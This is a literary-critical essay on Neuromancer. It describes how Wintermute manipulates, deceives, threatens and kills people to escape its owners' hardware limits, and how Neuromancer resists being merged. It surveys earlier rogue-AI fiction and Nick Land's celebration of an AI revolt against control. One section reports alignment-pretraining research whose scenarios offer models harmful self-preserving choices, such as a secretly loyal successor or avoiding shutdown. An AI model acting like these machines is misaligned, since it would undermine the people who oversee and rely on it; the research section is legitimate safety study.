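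In chapter 2, Case finds Linda's body at an arena in Chiba where Molly has taken him to watch knife fights. Molly has already caught one of the killers and made him talk. He said they found Linda trying to sell the computer memory she had stolen from Case, and that killing her was cheaper than paying. Case asks who sent them, and Molly hands him a bloodstained bag of preserved ginger, the sweet that Julius Deane is always eating.

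This gives Linda's death an ordinary criminal explanation. Case later suspects that Deane was acting for Wintermute, which was recruiting Case that same week and likes to work through other people. But it is hard to see what Wintermute gained, since Case had already had the surgery, was about to leave Japan, and was no longer with Linda. Perhaps a man with nobody to go back to is easier to manipulate, but no one in the novel says that Wintermute reasoned this way.

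In chapter 23, Case accuses Neuromancer of killing Linda Lee. Neuromancer denies it, but says it saw her death coming in details as small as Deane's account with a Hong Kong shirtmaker. It says it "intervened" when she took the stolen memory to her boyfriend, and brought her into itself.

The Linda Case meets on Neuromancer's beach helps explain what that means. She remembers her boyfriend running the stolen memory on a monitor and seeing pictures from her childhood, including a painted wooden duck, though Case knows the memory contained no pictures. Her next memory is of the beach. She doesn't mention the arena or the laser that killed her. The simplest reading is that Neuromancer reached her through the monitor and copied her, and that the living Linda was killed afterward.

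If so, Neuromancer did not kill her, but it foresaw her death and apparently did nothing to prevent it. It compares its foresight to a surgeon seeing the shadow of a tumour on a patient's scan, but a surgeon would be expected to operate, and Neuromancer kept a copy of her instead. It admits that it hoped to use her to bring Case there as well. Her death gave Neuromancer, Wintermute's opponent, the one person who might make Case give up the run, which is another reason to doubt that Wintermute ordered it.

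### Why Neuromancer resists

Neuromancer already has the personality that Wintermute lacks, so it has much less to gain from the merger. It also expects to lose what it has. In chapter 23 it tells Case that it will soon die "in one sense", as Wintermute will. It has copied Riviera's eyes because it finds them beautiful, and it hopes to keep them "if I am allowed", so it evidently does not expect to control the new mind.

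Neuromancer never explicitly says why it resists the merger. Taciuch suggests that it may be following its programming or may simply not want to die. *Wintermute, Neuromancer and Manipulation* is closer to the second view, describing Neuromancer as wanting to stay on its own. The two explanations are compatible. Wintermute was built with a need to merge, and readers still say it wants to merge. Marie-France could likewise have built reluctance into Neuromancer, although nobody in the book says she did.

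Neuromancer may also be protecting the people it stores. It explains its name as a blend of nerves, romancer and necromancer, a person who calls up the dead, but then corrects itself: "I am the dead, and their land." Linda is one of the people it stores, so a threat to Neuromancer is also a threat to her.

3Jane believes the second voice in the cores gave up years ago, but it has been trying to influence Case. In chapter 12, the artificial stars over Freeside rearrange into Linda's face. In chapter 15, while Case watches through Molly's eyes, the face of Ashpool's murdered clone turns into Linda's. Case blames Wintermute at the time, but on the beach he decides Neuromancer did both. When he later complains to Neuromancer about them, it denies only the killing.

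### The beach

Neuromancer tricks Case into connecting his deck in the villa's library, and Case finds himself alone on cold, silver-grey sand. He weeps, wets himself and walks until he sees a light from a concrete bunker, where Linda is sitting by a driftwood fire. She is the girl he remembers from their first trip to Tokyo rather than the addict he left in Chiba.

He refuses her food and her bed and spends the night by the door, telling Neuromancer that he knows what it is doing. In the morning he eats emergency rations washed up on the shore and complains that there are no cigarettes. On the second night he sleeps with her. He still knows that the beach is a model made from a stranger's memory, but Gibson writes that "it no longer mattered, what he knew".

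The next morning, in chapter 21, Neuromancer appears as a thin boy playing in the surf and asks Case to stay. It tells him that if Linda is a ghost, she doesn't know it, and he won't either, but that "the choice is yours." Case has already guessed that his body is lying in the library with its brain stopped and will soon be dead if he stays. He gives Linda his jacket, in case she is really there, and walks away with his eyes closed.

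Case is following music. Maelcum has been standing over him in the library for about five minutes and wanted to unplug him, but Wintermute told him not to and had him put his headphones over Case's ears. They were playing Zion dub, the kind of music Wintermute had used to win over the colony's elders. Maelcum also stuck two of Case's stimulant patches on Case's wrist. The music gave Case a way out, but he still had to leave Linda. Neuromancer treats that decision as the one that beat it, because she was its "last line of defense".

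Wintermute had tried to use Linda too, in the arcade in chapter 9, but it wanted a mouthpiece and she fell apart within minutes. Neuromancer's Linda has a mind of her own. Neuromancer says it doesn't know her thoughts, and it cannot stop her when she runs into the sea in a panic. Taciuch describes her as a personality that is alive in the matrix. She is much more persuasive than Wintermute's version because she means what she says and doesn't know that Neuromancer is using her as bait.

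Neuromancer treats Case better than Wintermute does in one respect. It tells him what it is and lets him leave, whereas Wintermute never offers to remove the poison if he gives up the job. But Neuromancer does this only after it has trapped him with a borrowed face and stopped his brain, and after he has slept with Linda. Wintermute keeps Case frightened, angry and busy because it needs him to work, while Neuromancer needs him to do nothing and offers him a place where he would have no reason to act. Neuromancer calls its own methods "far more subtle", and they nearly succeed.

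### Reaching 3Jane

Wintermute takes no visible part in the confrontation at 3Jane's pool in chapter 22. Riviera has Molly's gun, and Hideo has put an arrow through Maelcum's arm. Riviera announces that it ends here. Case answers, on impulse, that 3Jane may not go along with that. Through Molly's ears, he has heard 3Jane call Riviera boring and talk of nursing Molly back to health.

Case then tells 3Jane about the beach. She recognises it as the place in Morocco where her mother, Marie-France, spent a summer alone as a girl and worked out the basis of her philosophy. Neuromancer had trapped Case there to stop the run, but in doing so gave him the one piece of news that could hold 3Jane's attention.

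Riviera tries to shoot Case. Hideo, who has been treating Maelcum's wound, throws a piece of the arrow into Riviera's hand without an order from 3Jane. Riviera blinds him with lasers, but Hideo practises archery in the dark and goes after him anyway. That leaves 3Jane unguarded, and Maelcum picks up his shotgun. Wintermute had told Case to kill Riviera, but Case never touches him, because Hideo's arrow and Molly's poison stop Riviera instead.

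### "Take your word, thief"

In the terminal room, Case plugs his deck into the back of the jewelled head, and the icebreaker smashes through the ICE. Inside, the company's data looks like a city of identical skyscrapers. A huge shadow rises towards Case and the Flatline, who steers straight into it. Case comes out above the beach, where Neuromancer tells him he has already won. When he objects that nobody has spoken the password, it tells him to switch to Molly's senses.

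Molly has her hands around 3Jane's throat. 3Jane is terrified but also aroused, and Case realises that she wants Molly to do it. The threat therefore can't force her to reveal the password, and if Molly killed her, the password would be lost.

So Case argues with her. He shouts that nothing will ever change for her if she keeps the word, and that she will end up like her father, tearing down the villa's walls and building them back tighter. He says he has no idea what will happen if Wintermute wins, "but it'll change something!" 3Jane goes limp. She describes a palace in Mantua with a series of ever smaller rooms for the court dwarfs, and says that her family has already built a grander version. Then she looks at Case and says, "Take your word, thief."

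In chapter 19, 3Jane had refused to give up the password because she feared trouble with the Turing police and thought the "ghosts" were unreliable. Case persuades her without answering either objection. He describes a life she already recognises as hers, and his recklessness about the outcome seems to help. That recklessness also comes close to proving Michèle right about him.

3Jane's consent is hardly free, with Molly's hands still on her neck. But violence alone had not moved her, nor had Wintermute, although it had been talking to her since she was a child. Wintermute had always planned for a person to persuade her to say the password. It intended Molly to do this, but Case made the argument that worked.

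### The use of hatred

Case still has to reach the lock that guards the AIs' hardwiring, beneath the skyscrapers. Neuromancer has stopped resisting, but hundreds of the company's own defences rise like leeches made of light and begin to weaken the icebreaker. The Flatline, the faster pilot, has gone. Wintermute tells Case that the brain has triggers and that hate will pull them.

Wintermute's advice to hate is partly about chemistry. Gibson writes of the brain's "vast pharmacy", and Case's hatred flows into his hands until he flies better than he ever has. Taciuch points out that this rage depends on a real body. The Flatline is a construct and could not have supplied it, since nothing bothers him. Wintermute needs a living man for the last few seconds because it cannot hate either.

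Case turns the hatred on himself, and the "clarity and singleness of his wish to die" finally gives him the skill to get the icebreaker to its target. He has had this wish throughout. Armitage's profile described him as suicidal in chapter 2, which sounded like a reason not to hire him.

As Case drives the Kuang virus into the base of the first tower, he touches the switch that connects him to the room. His voice sounds like a bird's cry, and 3Jane answers with three high, pure notes. Gibson calls this "a true name" and never spells it out.

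### What the merged mind says

The novel does not describe the merger itself. Case drifts through memories of Chiba and wakes to the terminal singing about Swiss bank accounts, payments to Zion, passports, and deep changes to the memory of the Turing police. Molly later tells him that the merged mind went so far into his head that it made his brain produce the enzyme that releases the poison sacs. He now needs only a change of blood. The mind has kept Wintermute's promise, though it altered his body without asking, as the surgeons did. 3Jane waves goodbye and goes to meet her brother.

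When the new mind visits Case in the coda, it tells him it is no longer Wintermute. "I'm the matrix," it says, the sum total of the works. Case asks if this is what 3Jane's mother wanted, and it says no, because she couldn't have imagined what it would be like. When he asks if it is running the world now, or if it is God, it replies, "Things aren't different. Things are things." It says it spends its time talking to its own kind.

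That answer would comfort Michèle only if someone else could confirm it. Case doesn't press the mind on its description of itself, and one of the mind's first acts was to erase the evidence from the records of the agency that might have checked.

Neuromancer's fears, at least, seem to have been exaggerated. On the last pages, Case sees three figures in cyberspace. The boy still has Riviera's eyes, and Linda is still wearing the jacket. The third figure, with an arm across her shoulders, is Case himself. He had refused to stay on the beach, but some version of him seems to have stayed without anyone asking him.

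## Where the portrait came from and whom it influenced

In August 1986, two years after *Neuromancer* came out, Gibson told the critic Larry McCaffery that he had begun it with no clear idea of how it would end, "except that the gangsters had to score big" (*An Interview with William Gibson*). The editor Terry Carr had offered him a contract when Gibson thought he was still four or five years away from writing a novel. Gibson accepted almost without thinking and started work in what he called "blind animal panic".

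### A plot he could trust

Gibson took Molly from one of his short stories and the setting from another. He had sent in an outline titled *Jacked In*, but he told McCaffery that he had no preset notion of where he was going, so he needed a plot he already felt comfortable with. He settled on a gang of criminals and one big robbery. He then rewrote the first two-thirds of the book a dozen times, partly for style and partly to make the plot "seem vaguely plausible" and to cover up "some of the shabbier coincidences".

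Wintermute is very useful to a writer with that problem, because an employer who watches everyone and arranges things in advance can explain almost any coincidence. For example, Case gets suspiciously easy access to Corto's file, which Wintermute had assembled. Gibson never says he gave Wintermute its reach to patch the plot, but some of the AI's cunning may have begun that way.

Other parts of the portrait came from the crime story. A robber who cannot enter the building has to hire people who can, keep them from learning too much and hold something over the ones he doesn't trust. Gibson also says that the film *Escape from New York* (1981) had "a real influence" on the novel. He mentions only a warden's passing remark about a flight over Leningrad. He admired how much it implied, and it resembles the early hints about Corto's raid. The warden also has capsules injected into the hero's arteries,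 where they will dissolve and kill him unless he finishes his mission in time. Case's toxin sacs are so similar that Gibson probably had the film in mind, consciously or not.

In the magazine version of the interview, McCaffery does not ask about either AI, and Gibson does not bring them up. Gibson does say that computers in his books are "simply a metaphor for human memory", which suits a story in which one AI speaks through Case's memories and the other stores the dead. In the longer version, he calls the beach scene "the emotional crux of the book". In that scene Case has to give up Linda, and the AI manipulating him is Neuromancer rather than Wintermute.

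Gibson has kept the same working habits. In The Paris Review's *The Art of Fiction No. 211*, he says that he plans nothing beyond a novel's first sentence, and that his method leaves him "devoid of much theoretical or philosophical rationale" for how a story turns out. This suggests that he didn't design Wintermute to illustrate an argument about AI, though he may have absorbed a theory without noticing.

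### Accuracy without foresight

Gibson wrote Neuromancer on a manual typewriter and did not know that computers had disc drives. When he later bought an Apple II, he rang the shop to ask what the noise was, which came from the drive. Vice quotes him as saying that, fortunately, he knew "absolutely nothing about computers". He got the phrase "virus program" from a former Pentagon computer operator, who told him about little programs that hid from the staff sent to wipe them. He did not meet anyone who really knew what a virus was until after the novel came out.

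It is therefore hard to argue that Gibson foresaw a technical problem by reasoning from how computers work to what a more powerful one would do. He told McCaffery that he does not extrapolate as science fiction writers are supposed to, and that "specific predictions" are not his aim. As a set of predictions, the book does poorly. In Kluger (2020), *Sci-Fi Novelist William Gibson on the Invention of the Term "Cyberspace"*, Gibson points out that the Soviet Union survives in the novel and that there are no mobile phones, which is why Wintermute first calls Case on a pay phone. He told Michigan Public (2020) that the novel's cyberspace is nothing like the internet.

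A portrait can be accurate without being a forecast. A playwright who has never worked in a bank may create a convincing embezzler because he understands what someone with debts, a secret and access to money is likely to do. If a cashier in the next town later does the same thing, the play was right about embezzlers, but the playwright did not predict the cashier. Gibson similarly understood how someone blocked from a fixed goal might use other people. He put a machine in that situation, and any real machine in a similar one might behave similarly.

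A forecast would also need to give a reason to expect such machines. In Gibson's novel, Wintermute exists because one rich woman dreamed of an immortal family, which is no basis for predicting what AI companies would later build.

Gibson's later remarks on AI do not set out a theory either. He has said that when he was writing *Mona Lisa Overdrive*, his only image for total artificial intelligence came from a Borges story about a point in space that contains every other point. He told Gizmodo that he wasn't convinced anything would ever become an AI "in the sense that we've imagined AI", and wondered whether the real thing might instead consist largely of human beings. By 2020 he had written another novel with an AI in it, *Agency*. When Kluger asked whether he expected such AIs to exist, he replied that he was "not positive" and that even experts disagreed.

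### Earlier machines

Wintermute came well before the AI systems of the 2020s but fairly late in fiction, since writers had been imagining disobedient computers for decades. Gibson has mentioned Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), in which a supercomputer tortures the last human beings, as a forerunner of cyberspace.

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the United States hands control of its nuclear missiles to a computer sealed inside a mountain, then learns that the Soviet Union has built one too. The two machines demand a link, fire missiles when the governments cut it, and then join to rule the world. So Gibson did not invent the merger of two AIs. But Colossus hardly needs to manipulate anybody, because it can destroy a city when anyone resists. Instead, its designer, Forbin, has to resort to deception, pretending that a colleague is his lover so that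 they can talk in private.

HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), runs a spaceship and must hide the real purpose of the voyage from the two astronauts who are awake. When they plan to disconnect it, it reads their lips, kills one of them and the sleeping crew, and locks the other outside. Like Wintermute, HAL deceives and kills people for the sake of a mission. But HAL believes it can finish the mission alone, so it treats the astronauts as obstacles, whereas Wintermute needs its crew to succeed.

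Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) comes closer to Wintermute. A student writes a program to break into computers and designs it to seek more memory and avoid detection. It spreads from machine to machine, becomes conscious, and enlists him to help build it better hardware because it cannot build things itself.

The closest earlier parallel is the Mailman in Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981). Hackers meet in a shared imaginary landscape that represents the world's computer networks, and the Mailman recruits some of them with promises of power. The heroes suspect an invader from space, but the Mailman is a neglected government security program. It always replies after a delay because it could not pass for a person in real time. Wintermute also has trouble talking like a person. Vinge's story also has a hacker who is forced to work, though government agents threaten him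 rather than the AI.

| Work | The machine's goal | What limits it | How it uses people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Colossus* | To prevent war, and later to rule | Very little once it controls the missiles | Gives orders, backed by nuclear threats |
| *2001* | To complete the mission | The crew can disconnect it | Misleads them, then kills all but one |
| *The Adolescence of P-1* | To survive and gain memory | It lives on other people's computers and must hide | Enlists its creator |
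| *True Names* | To protect its system, and later to control far more | It cannot imitate a person in live conversation | Recruits hackers under a false identity |
| *Neuromancer* | The merger, for a reason it doesn't know | The law, its hardware, a missing self, an unknowable password | Hires, deceives, threatens and kills |

Only the dates and the likeness between their work suggest that Gibson borrowed from Vinge. Gibson names other writers to McCaffery, but not Vinge. He has also talked about "steam-engine time", when many writers arrive at the same idea at once for no obvious reason, and he expected others to be working on something like cyberspace.

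Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, had described part of the danger in his 1960 paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He argued that people who start a machine they cannot easily interfere with should be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. The mistake he warned against is much like the one Marie-France made with Wintermute. Gibson took the "cyber" in "cyberspace" from Wiener's word "cybernetics", but he says he knew the word mainly from science fiction.

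In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good, who later advised on the film of *2001*, reasoned that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer one, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In *Neuromancer*, the Turing police exist to stop the first step of that process. Neither essay is about a machine that gets what it wants by recruiting people.

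### What Gibson added

Most elements of Wintermute predate the novel's publication in 1984. Gibson's main addition is his attention to how the AI manipulates people. P-1 and the Mailman recruit people, but Wintermute finds a different way to influence each member of a crew, and it builds one of them a new personality. Gibson also tells the story from the point of view of Case, whom Wintermute is manipulating, so the reader has to guess along with him which of his feelings are his own.

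Wintermute's limits are also more inventive than those in the four earlier stories, none of which has an equivalent of the password. Wintermute is dangerous partly because it lacks things that only people can provide, unlike HAL and Colossus, which are dangerous because they control so much.

Gibson also leaves open whether people are better or worse off because Wintermute gets what it wants. By contrast, HAL and the Mailman lose, and Colossus becomes a tyrant.

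### Influence and resemblance

*Neuromancer*'s best-documented influence on people who work with computers is on their vocabulary. John Perry Barlow, who co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, used the word "cyberspace" and mentioned the novel in a 1992 speech to American intelligence officials. The software company Autodesk used the word for a product, to Gibson's dismay. The novel had sold more than a million copies in English by 2004, and Apple's television adaptation is due on 22 January 2027, according to MacDonald (2026), in *Here's our first look at Apple TV's Neuromancer adaptation*.

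Gibson denies that he shaped what technologists built, and says they got their ideas from the same place he did. His denial doesn't settle the matter, because an author cannot know what every reader took from a book, but it is consistent with the fact that Vinge described a similar world three years before Neuromancer.

Showing that the book influenced AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, would require separate evidence, such as a researcher who traces an idea to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of one of the field's first organisations, has provided this kind of evidence for Vinge, writing that a passage in a Vinge collection decided what he would do with his life. Similar evidence for Gibson could come from a survey asking researchers what drew them to the work, or from a paper that cites Wintermute and builds on it.

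In his ITPro column, Ranger writes that Gibson "absolutely got it right" that AI and the laws governing it would become a major issue. Like the readings of Wintermute as a story about AI alignment, this is a claim about resemblance and doesn't show that the novel influenced anyone. Lawmakers could write rules for AI without having heard of the Turing police, and Ranger doesn't suggest that any of them took the idea from the novel.

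### Hostile machines as training data

Stories about AI could also influence AI systems directly. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a huge sample of writing, much of it from the web. Further training, called post-training, then turns it into an assistant. The pretraining text includes a great deal about machines that turn on people, and a model that has learned how AIs usually behave in such texts might behave that way itself.

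*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that pessimistic writing about AI could become a self-fulfilling prophecy when models are trained on it. It cites an experiment from the same year in which training a model on documents about reward hacking, or cheating to get a high score, made it more inclined to cheat. The paper suggests filtering pessimistic writing out of the training data, but notes that this might make models less capable.

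In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the idea by training four versions of a fairly small model (6.9 billion parameters) from scratch. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI, along with passages about sinister non-human minds such as HAL. For the other two, they added artificial documents to the ordinary text, making up about 1% of the total. AIs behaved badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's. The documents included news articles, research papers, science fiction passages and film plots.

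The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The harmful option always offered something useful for many different goals, such as resources or avoiding shutdown. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not the second, so that the researchers could see whether the effect would spread.

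| Training text | Harmful choices, first set | Harmful choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The bad examples had a small effect that did not carry over to the second set. A model that guessed would choose the harmful option about half the time, so a score of 51% is little evidence of a preference for harmful options. The good examples had a much larger effect, which did carry over.

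After Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training and told them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to correct. But adding the bad examples only towards the end of pretraining could leave a model worse even after post-training.

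These results support the general worry, but they do not show that novels are the cause. Besides fiction, the filter removed news and technical writing, including safety researchers' warnings. The models were small, and their task of choosing between two written answers is much easier than carrying out a plan like Wintermute's. No version of the experiment isolated *Neuromancer*, so the results cannot show whether Gibson's book has made any AI system more manipulative.

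The good examples may have worked so well because many of them show an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it. Filtered training text rarely shows an AI facing that choice. *Neuromancer* would not add such examples, since Wintermute never gives up a useful plan to avoid hurting someone.

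## How literary critics and philosophers read Wintermute

Critics were arguing about Wintermute long before anyone trained a language model on stories about machines. They mostly ask what the AI means within the novel, and whether a reader should be glad when it gets what it wants. Their evidence is the text, so it can support a reading of the novel but can't establish how real AI systems behave. Similarly, a critic can use *Moby-Dick* to show that Captain Ahab thinks the whale hates him and that Melville gives the reader grounds to doubt it, but not to find out whether real whales bear grudges.

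Criticism can establish whether a view of Wintermute fits the passages in *Neuromancer*, but not how a real machine would behave. A story may suggest what to look for in a real system, but people have to observe the system to find out whether it is there. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) argues that science fiction gives people ways of framing AI that they can adapt as the technology changes. It also warns that apocalyptic stories may undermine confidence in useful applications.

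### Half of a mind

Taciuch's teaching notes describe Wintermute as intellect without a self, and academic critics have taken a similar view. *The Arc of Our Destruction* (Easterbrook, 1992) contrasts the hacker Case, who wants to leave his body and live in cyberspace, with the AIs, which want to get past their material limits and acquire human consciousness and personality. On this view, Wintermute can become something new only by merging with Neuromancer, which can create personality.

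The best support for this reading comes from the coda, where Case thinks of Wintermute as "hive mind" and of Neuromancer as personality and immortality. Wintermute's remark in chapter 18 that it needs borrowed faces because it has so little personality also supports it. Read this way, the merger looks like a recovery, or even a marriage.

Wintermute never says that it wants a self. In the speech comparing itself to salmon, it mentions only a compulsion. Easterbrook partly concedes this when he traces the AIs' desire to Marie-France's vision of the family's future and calls it a human drive, which suggests that Wintermute's apparent longing may be hers.

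Gibson's second novel, *Count Zero*, makes the recovery look less complete. Csicsery-Ronay (1995) points out in *Antimancer* that it takes place seven years later, when the merged mind has broken into fragments scattered through the matrix. He writes that only the AIs could ever be whole, not the human characters, and that by the second book even the AIs have lost that wholeness. But the sequel is weaker evidence than it seems, because Csicsery-Ronay himself reads it as Gibson's reversal of *Neuromancer* and calls it a "penance" for that book. Gibson may have meant the original merger as a completion and changed his mind later.

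### Pacts with a demon

Michèle, the Turing agent, brings the demon reading into the novel when she accuses Case of making a pact. The AI Neuromancer takes up the idea on the beach in chapter 21. "To call up a demon you must learn its name," it tells Case, adding that men once dreamed of this but that it is now real in another way. Case's job is to learn the long formal names of programs, which their owners try to hide. The password is a similar case, since the narration calls it "a true name".

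The comparison to a pact with a demon captures what Michèle is afraid of, but the order of the bargain is reversed. In the Faust legend, the devil serves the man for years and then collects his soul. Wintermute takes Case's service first and rewards him at the end, holding his body as security in the meantime, and Case never agreed to those terms. The name also has the opposite effect. A magician learns a demon's name to command it, but the word 3Jane speaks frees the merged mind, and nobody commands it afterwards.

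Readers who see Wintermute as a god rather than a demon can cite the burning bush, the sequels, and the coda, in which Case asks the merged mind whether it is God. Csicsery-Ronay describes Marie-France as the creator of the AIs that were to "divinize cyberspace". In the sequel *Count Zero*, hackers meet beings in the matrix that present themselves as loa, the spirits of voodoo. Gibson implies that they are fragments of the merged mind. Like Wintermute, they recruit human go-betweens and take on familiar forms, though Csicsery-Ronay finds them more dependent on people and more willing to help them.

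The critic John Christie, whom Csicsery-Ronay quotes, asks what humans could offer the godlike AIs, and he finds no answer in *Count Zero*. In *Neuromancer* the answer is clear, because Wintermute needs a word it cannot know and a living man to fly the icebreaker. Christie argues that Marie-France's program compels Wintermute to act. Once that program has run its course, Gibson has to use religious language to explain what the machines want, and Christie thinks this language fails. If he is right, religious language explains least in *Neuromancer*, where the reader already knows what the AI wants.

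Other critics treat Wintermute as menacing without reading it in theological terms. Easterbrook observes that Gibson's religious images always rest on some piece of technology. In *Count Zero*, for example, the spirits can possess a girl named Angie because her father has altered the structure of her brain. In a doctoral thesis at Warwick, Fisher (1999) reads *Neuromancer* as a kind of Gothic without the supernatural. This reading suits Wintermute, which frightens people much as a ghost would, but uses telephones, drones and a hacked lock.

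### An employer that nobody can kill

Easterbrook mainly argues that *Neuromancer* supports the corporate culture that cyberpunk writers claimed to revolt against, because its outlaws serve the powers they appear to resist. Molly despises the Tessier-Ashpools, yet she works for machines that belong to the man she shoots. The company's logo appears even in Case's dream about the wasps' nest. When Wintermute lets him go, Case spends his money on a new pancreas so that amphetamines will work on him again. Easterbrook calls him "a pawn" of the AIs and of the way society distributes power. He describes the AIs as "ambiguously emancipated" and as products of a corporate dream.

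On this reading, Wintermute's treatment of the crew exaggerates ordinary employment. Wintermute assesses its recruits' medical records, supplies their equipment and discards the manager when he breaks down. Csicsery-Ronay makes the related point that the technology in the novel "employs, but excludes, human beings". A recent example of the approach is Murphy's (2024) critical companion to the novel, which, according to its publisher, takes up "capitalist realism", the sense that nobody can imagine an alternative to capitalism.

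In the key passage, in chapter 17, Case reflects that power in his world means corporate power, and that the great multinationals have achieved a kind of immortality. Killing a dozen executives would not kill such a company, because others are waiting to take their places and use the corporate memory. The company pursues its aims through people without depending on any one of them, which sounds very much like Wintermute.

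In the same passage, however, Case sets Tessier-Ashpool apart as "an atavism, a clan", a leftover from an older kind of power, and he senses the difference in the death of its founder. Wintermute's owners are therefore a poor example of the corporation that the reading needs. Wintermute itself is not much better, because a multinational can survive the loss of a dozen executives, while Wintermute has nobody in reserve. When the plan for the villa fails, it has to send in Case, its hacker, and it might have failed if it had lost him.

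Easterbrook also claims that Case "openly prefers the way things are". This is hard to reconcile with chapter 23, where Case persuades 3Jane to give up the password by shouting that it will change something. The claim fits much better with the coda, where Case goes home to the Sprawl, finds work and carries on much as he did before his employers crippled him.

The corporate reading explains what it is like to work for Wintermute better than it explains what Wintermute wants. A company that wanted profit would not spend its money breaking into its own computers, and ordinary business has no equivalent of an employer that doesn't know why it is pursuing its goal.

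### A prisoner's escape

In *VURT YOUR ENTHUSIASM (22)*, a short appreciation of the novel, Vaca (2024) describes Wintermute as an AI that wants to break free from its restraining programming, and adds, "don't we all?" Much in the novel supports this sympathy, including the family's ownership of Wintermute and the shackles in its hardware. Even Michèle, who wants to stop Wintermute, accuses Case of helping it "to free itself".

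*Enslaved Minds*, Kanta Dihal's chapter in the collection *AI Narratives* (2020), argues that intelligent machines might be justified in trying to break free, just as human slaves were right to rebel. In Dihal's account, people have long dreamed of a life of ease, and those who achieved it did so by handing their work to an exploited underclass. Machines have now taken over the worst of the manual labour without raising any great moral difficulty, but giving them mental faculties does raise one. Her examples are Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), the film *Blade Runner* (1982) and Jo Walton's *Thessaly* novels. She does not discuss *Neuromancer*, and her argument is harder to apply to Wintermute.

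Critics often stress that Wintermute's wish to escape is not its own. Ekman, in *Social Simulation in William Gibson's Neuromancer*, calls Marie-France's vision the origin of the novel's entire plot. Csicsery-Ronay goes further and compares her program to DNA, and the fates of Case, Molly and Armitage to the body that grows from it. Glenn Grant apparently agrees in his essay *Transcendence Through Detournement* (1990). According to a student's summary, *critical article 2* (2011), he sees every event in the book as serving Marie-France's attempt to overcome death. Détournement means turning existing material to a new use, which fairly describes what Wintermute did with Corto.

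If these critics are right, Wintermute escapes because its maker told it to. Its wish to escape could still matter, even if it came from somebody else's plan. People don't choose to dislike captivity, they are born that way, and a prisoner's wish to get out still matters.

Wintermute's treatment of others is a more serious problem for the liberation reading. It keeps Case obedient with poison, and it uses the Zionites, among others, whose religion preserves the memory of actual slavery. Delany's complaint about the Zionites' role should remind Wintermute's admirers of this. A reader might justify the killing of the Turing agents as self-defence, but not the killing of the boy who hid the key.

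The AI Neuromancer is even harder to fit into this reading. It lives under the same law as Wintermute, but Wintermute can become free only if Neuromancer gives up its separate existence against its will. *The Peculiar Dystopian Optimism of William Gibson's Neuromancer* (2022) describes the AIs as breaking their bonds with humans and looking for intellectual company elsewhere. This fits the merged mind, which talks to its own kind, but before the merger only Wintermute was trying to break free.

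### Nick Land and the intelligence from the future

The British philosopher Nick Land, who taught at the University of Warwick, admired Wintermute for many of the reasons that trouble other readers. RealClearBooks' *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026) describes a talk called "Meltdown" that he gave there to an eager audience in the spring of 1994. His essays from these years, reprinted in *Fanged Noumena*, mix philosophy with horror fiction and computer jargon, and they quote *Neuromancer* constantly.

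Some feedback keeps a system steady, as when a thermostat switches off the heating in a warm room. Other feedback amplifies a change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound becomes a howl. Land thinks that markets and computing amplify each other in this second way and that nobody can turn them down. In "Machinic Desire", which d'Ancona dates to 1993 in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, Land describes the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that has to assemble itself "entirely from its enemy's resources". The enemy is humanity. Williams (2013), in *Escape Velocities*, explains that the critic Benjamin Noys later coined "accelerationism" for positions of this kind, which hold that people should push capitalism through its limits rather than resist it.

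Wintermute is Land's favourite example of the invader. In "CyberGothic" he argues that human history reaches Gibson's twenty-first century only because the Turing police have frozen machine intelligence, and that Wintermute "is from the future to sort that out". In *Meltdown* he imagines AI arriving as a slave, with the Turing police already waiting, so it "has to be cunning from the start". He also lists "wintermutation" among the names for a coming revolt against every form of control.

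Land starts from the liberation reading but drops its concern with justice. He is excited that humans cannot hold Wintermute, but he does not argue that it deserves to be free. "Meltdown" describes humanity as a "drag" for the process to overcome. He finds the killing of the three Turing agents "elegant", and he covers Armitage's death in one sentence, in which Wintermute "junks him into a vacuum".

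Some of Land's criticism is good. His phrase about the enemy's resources accurately describes Wintermute's method: it gets its virus through one of its owners' subsidiaries, its commander from a hospital ward and its weapons from a resort's gardening equipment. Land also sees that manipulation is central to the book, writing that Wintermute can take hold of love and hate and switch them to its own war.

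Other parts of Land's reading contradict the novel. Land says that the Chinese virus deletes Neuromancer and frees Wintermute from its control, but Neuromancer, in the form of a boy, still appears on the last pages. Land also compares Wintermute's mind to a wasps' nest, and the phrase "hive mind" in the coda gives him some support. But in chapter 14 Wintermute tells Case that the nest is the closest thing in Case's memory to what the Tessier-Ashpools wanted to be, and it chose the image to make him hate them.

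Land's largest claim, that Wintermute comes from the future, also conflicts with Gibson's plot. Land quotes Neuromancer's speech saying that Marie-France "prepared this road", but in the novel Wintermute's drive comes from her, and she died decades earlier. "Meltdown" also says that nothing human will make it out of the near future, whereas Gibson ends with Case buying organs and looking for work.

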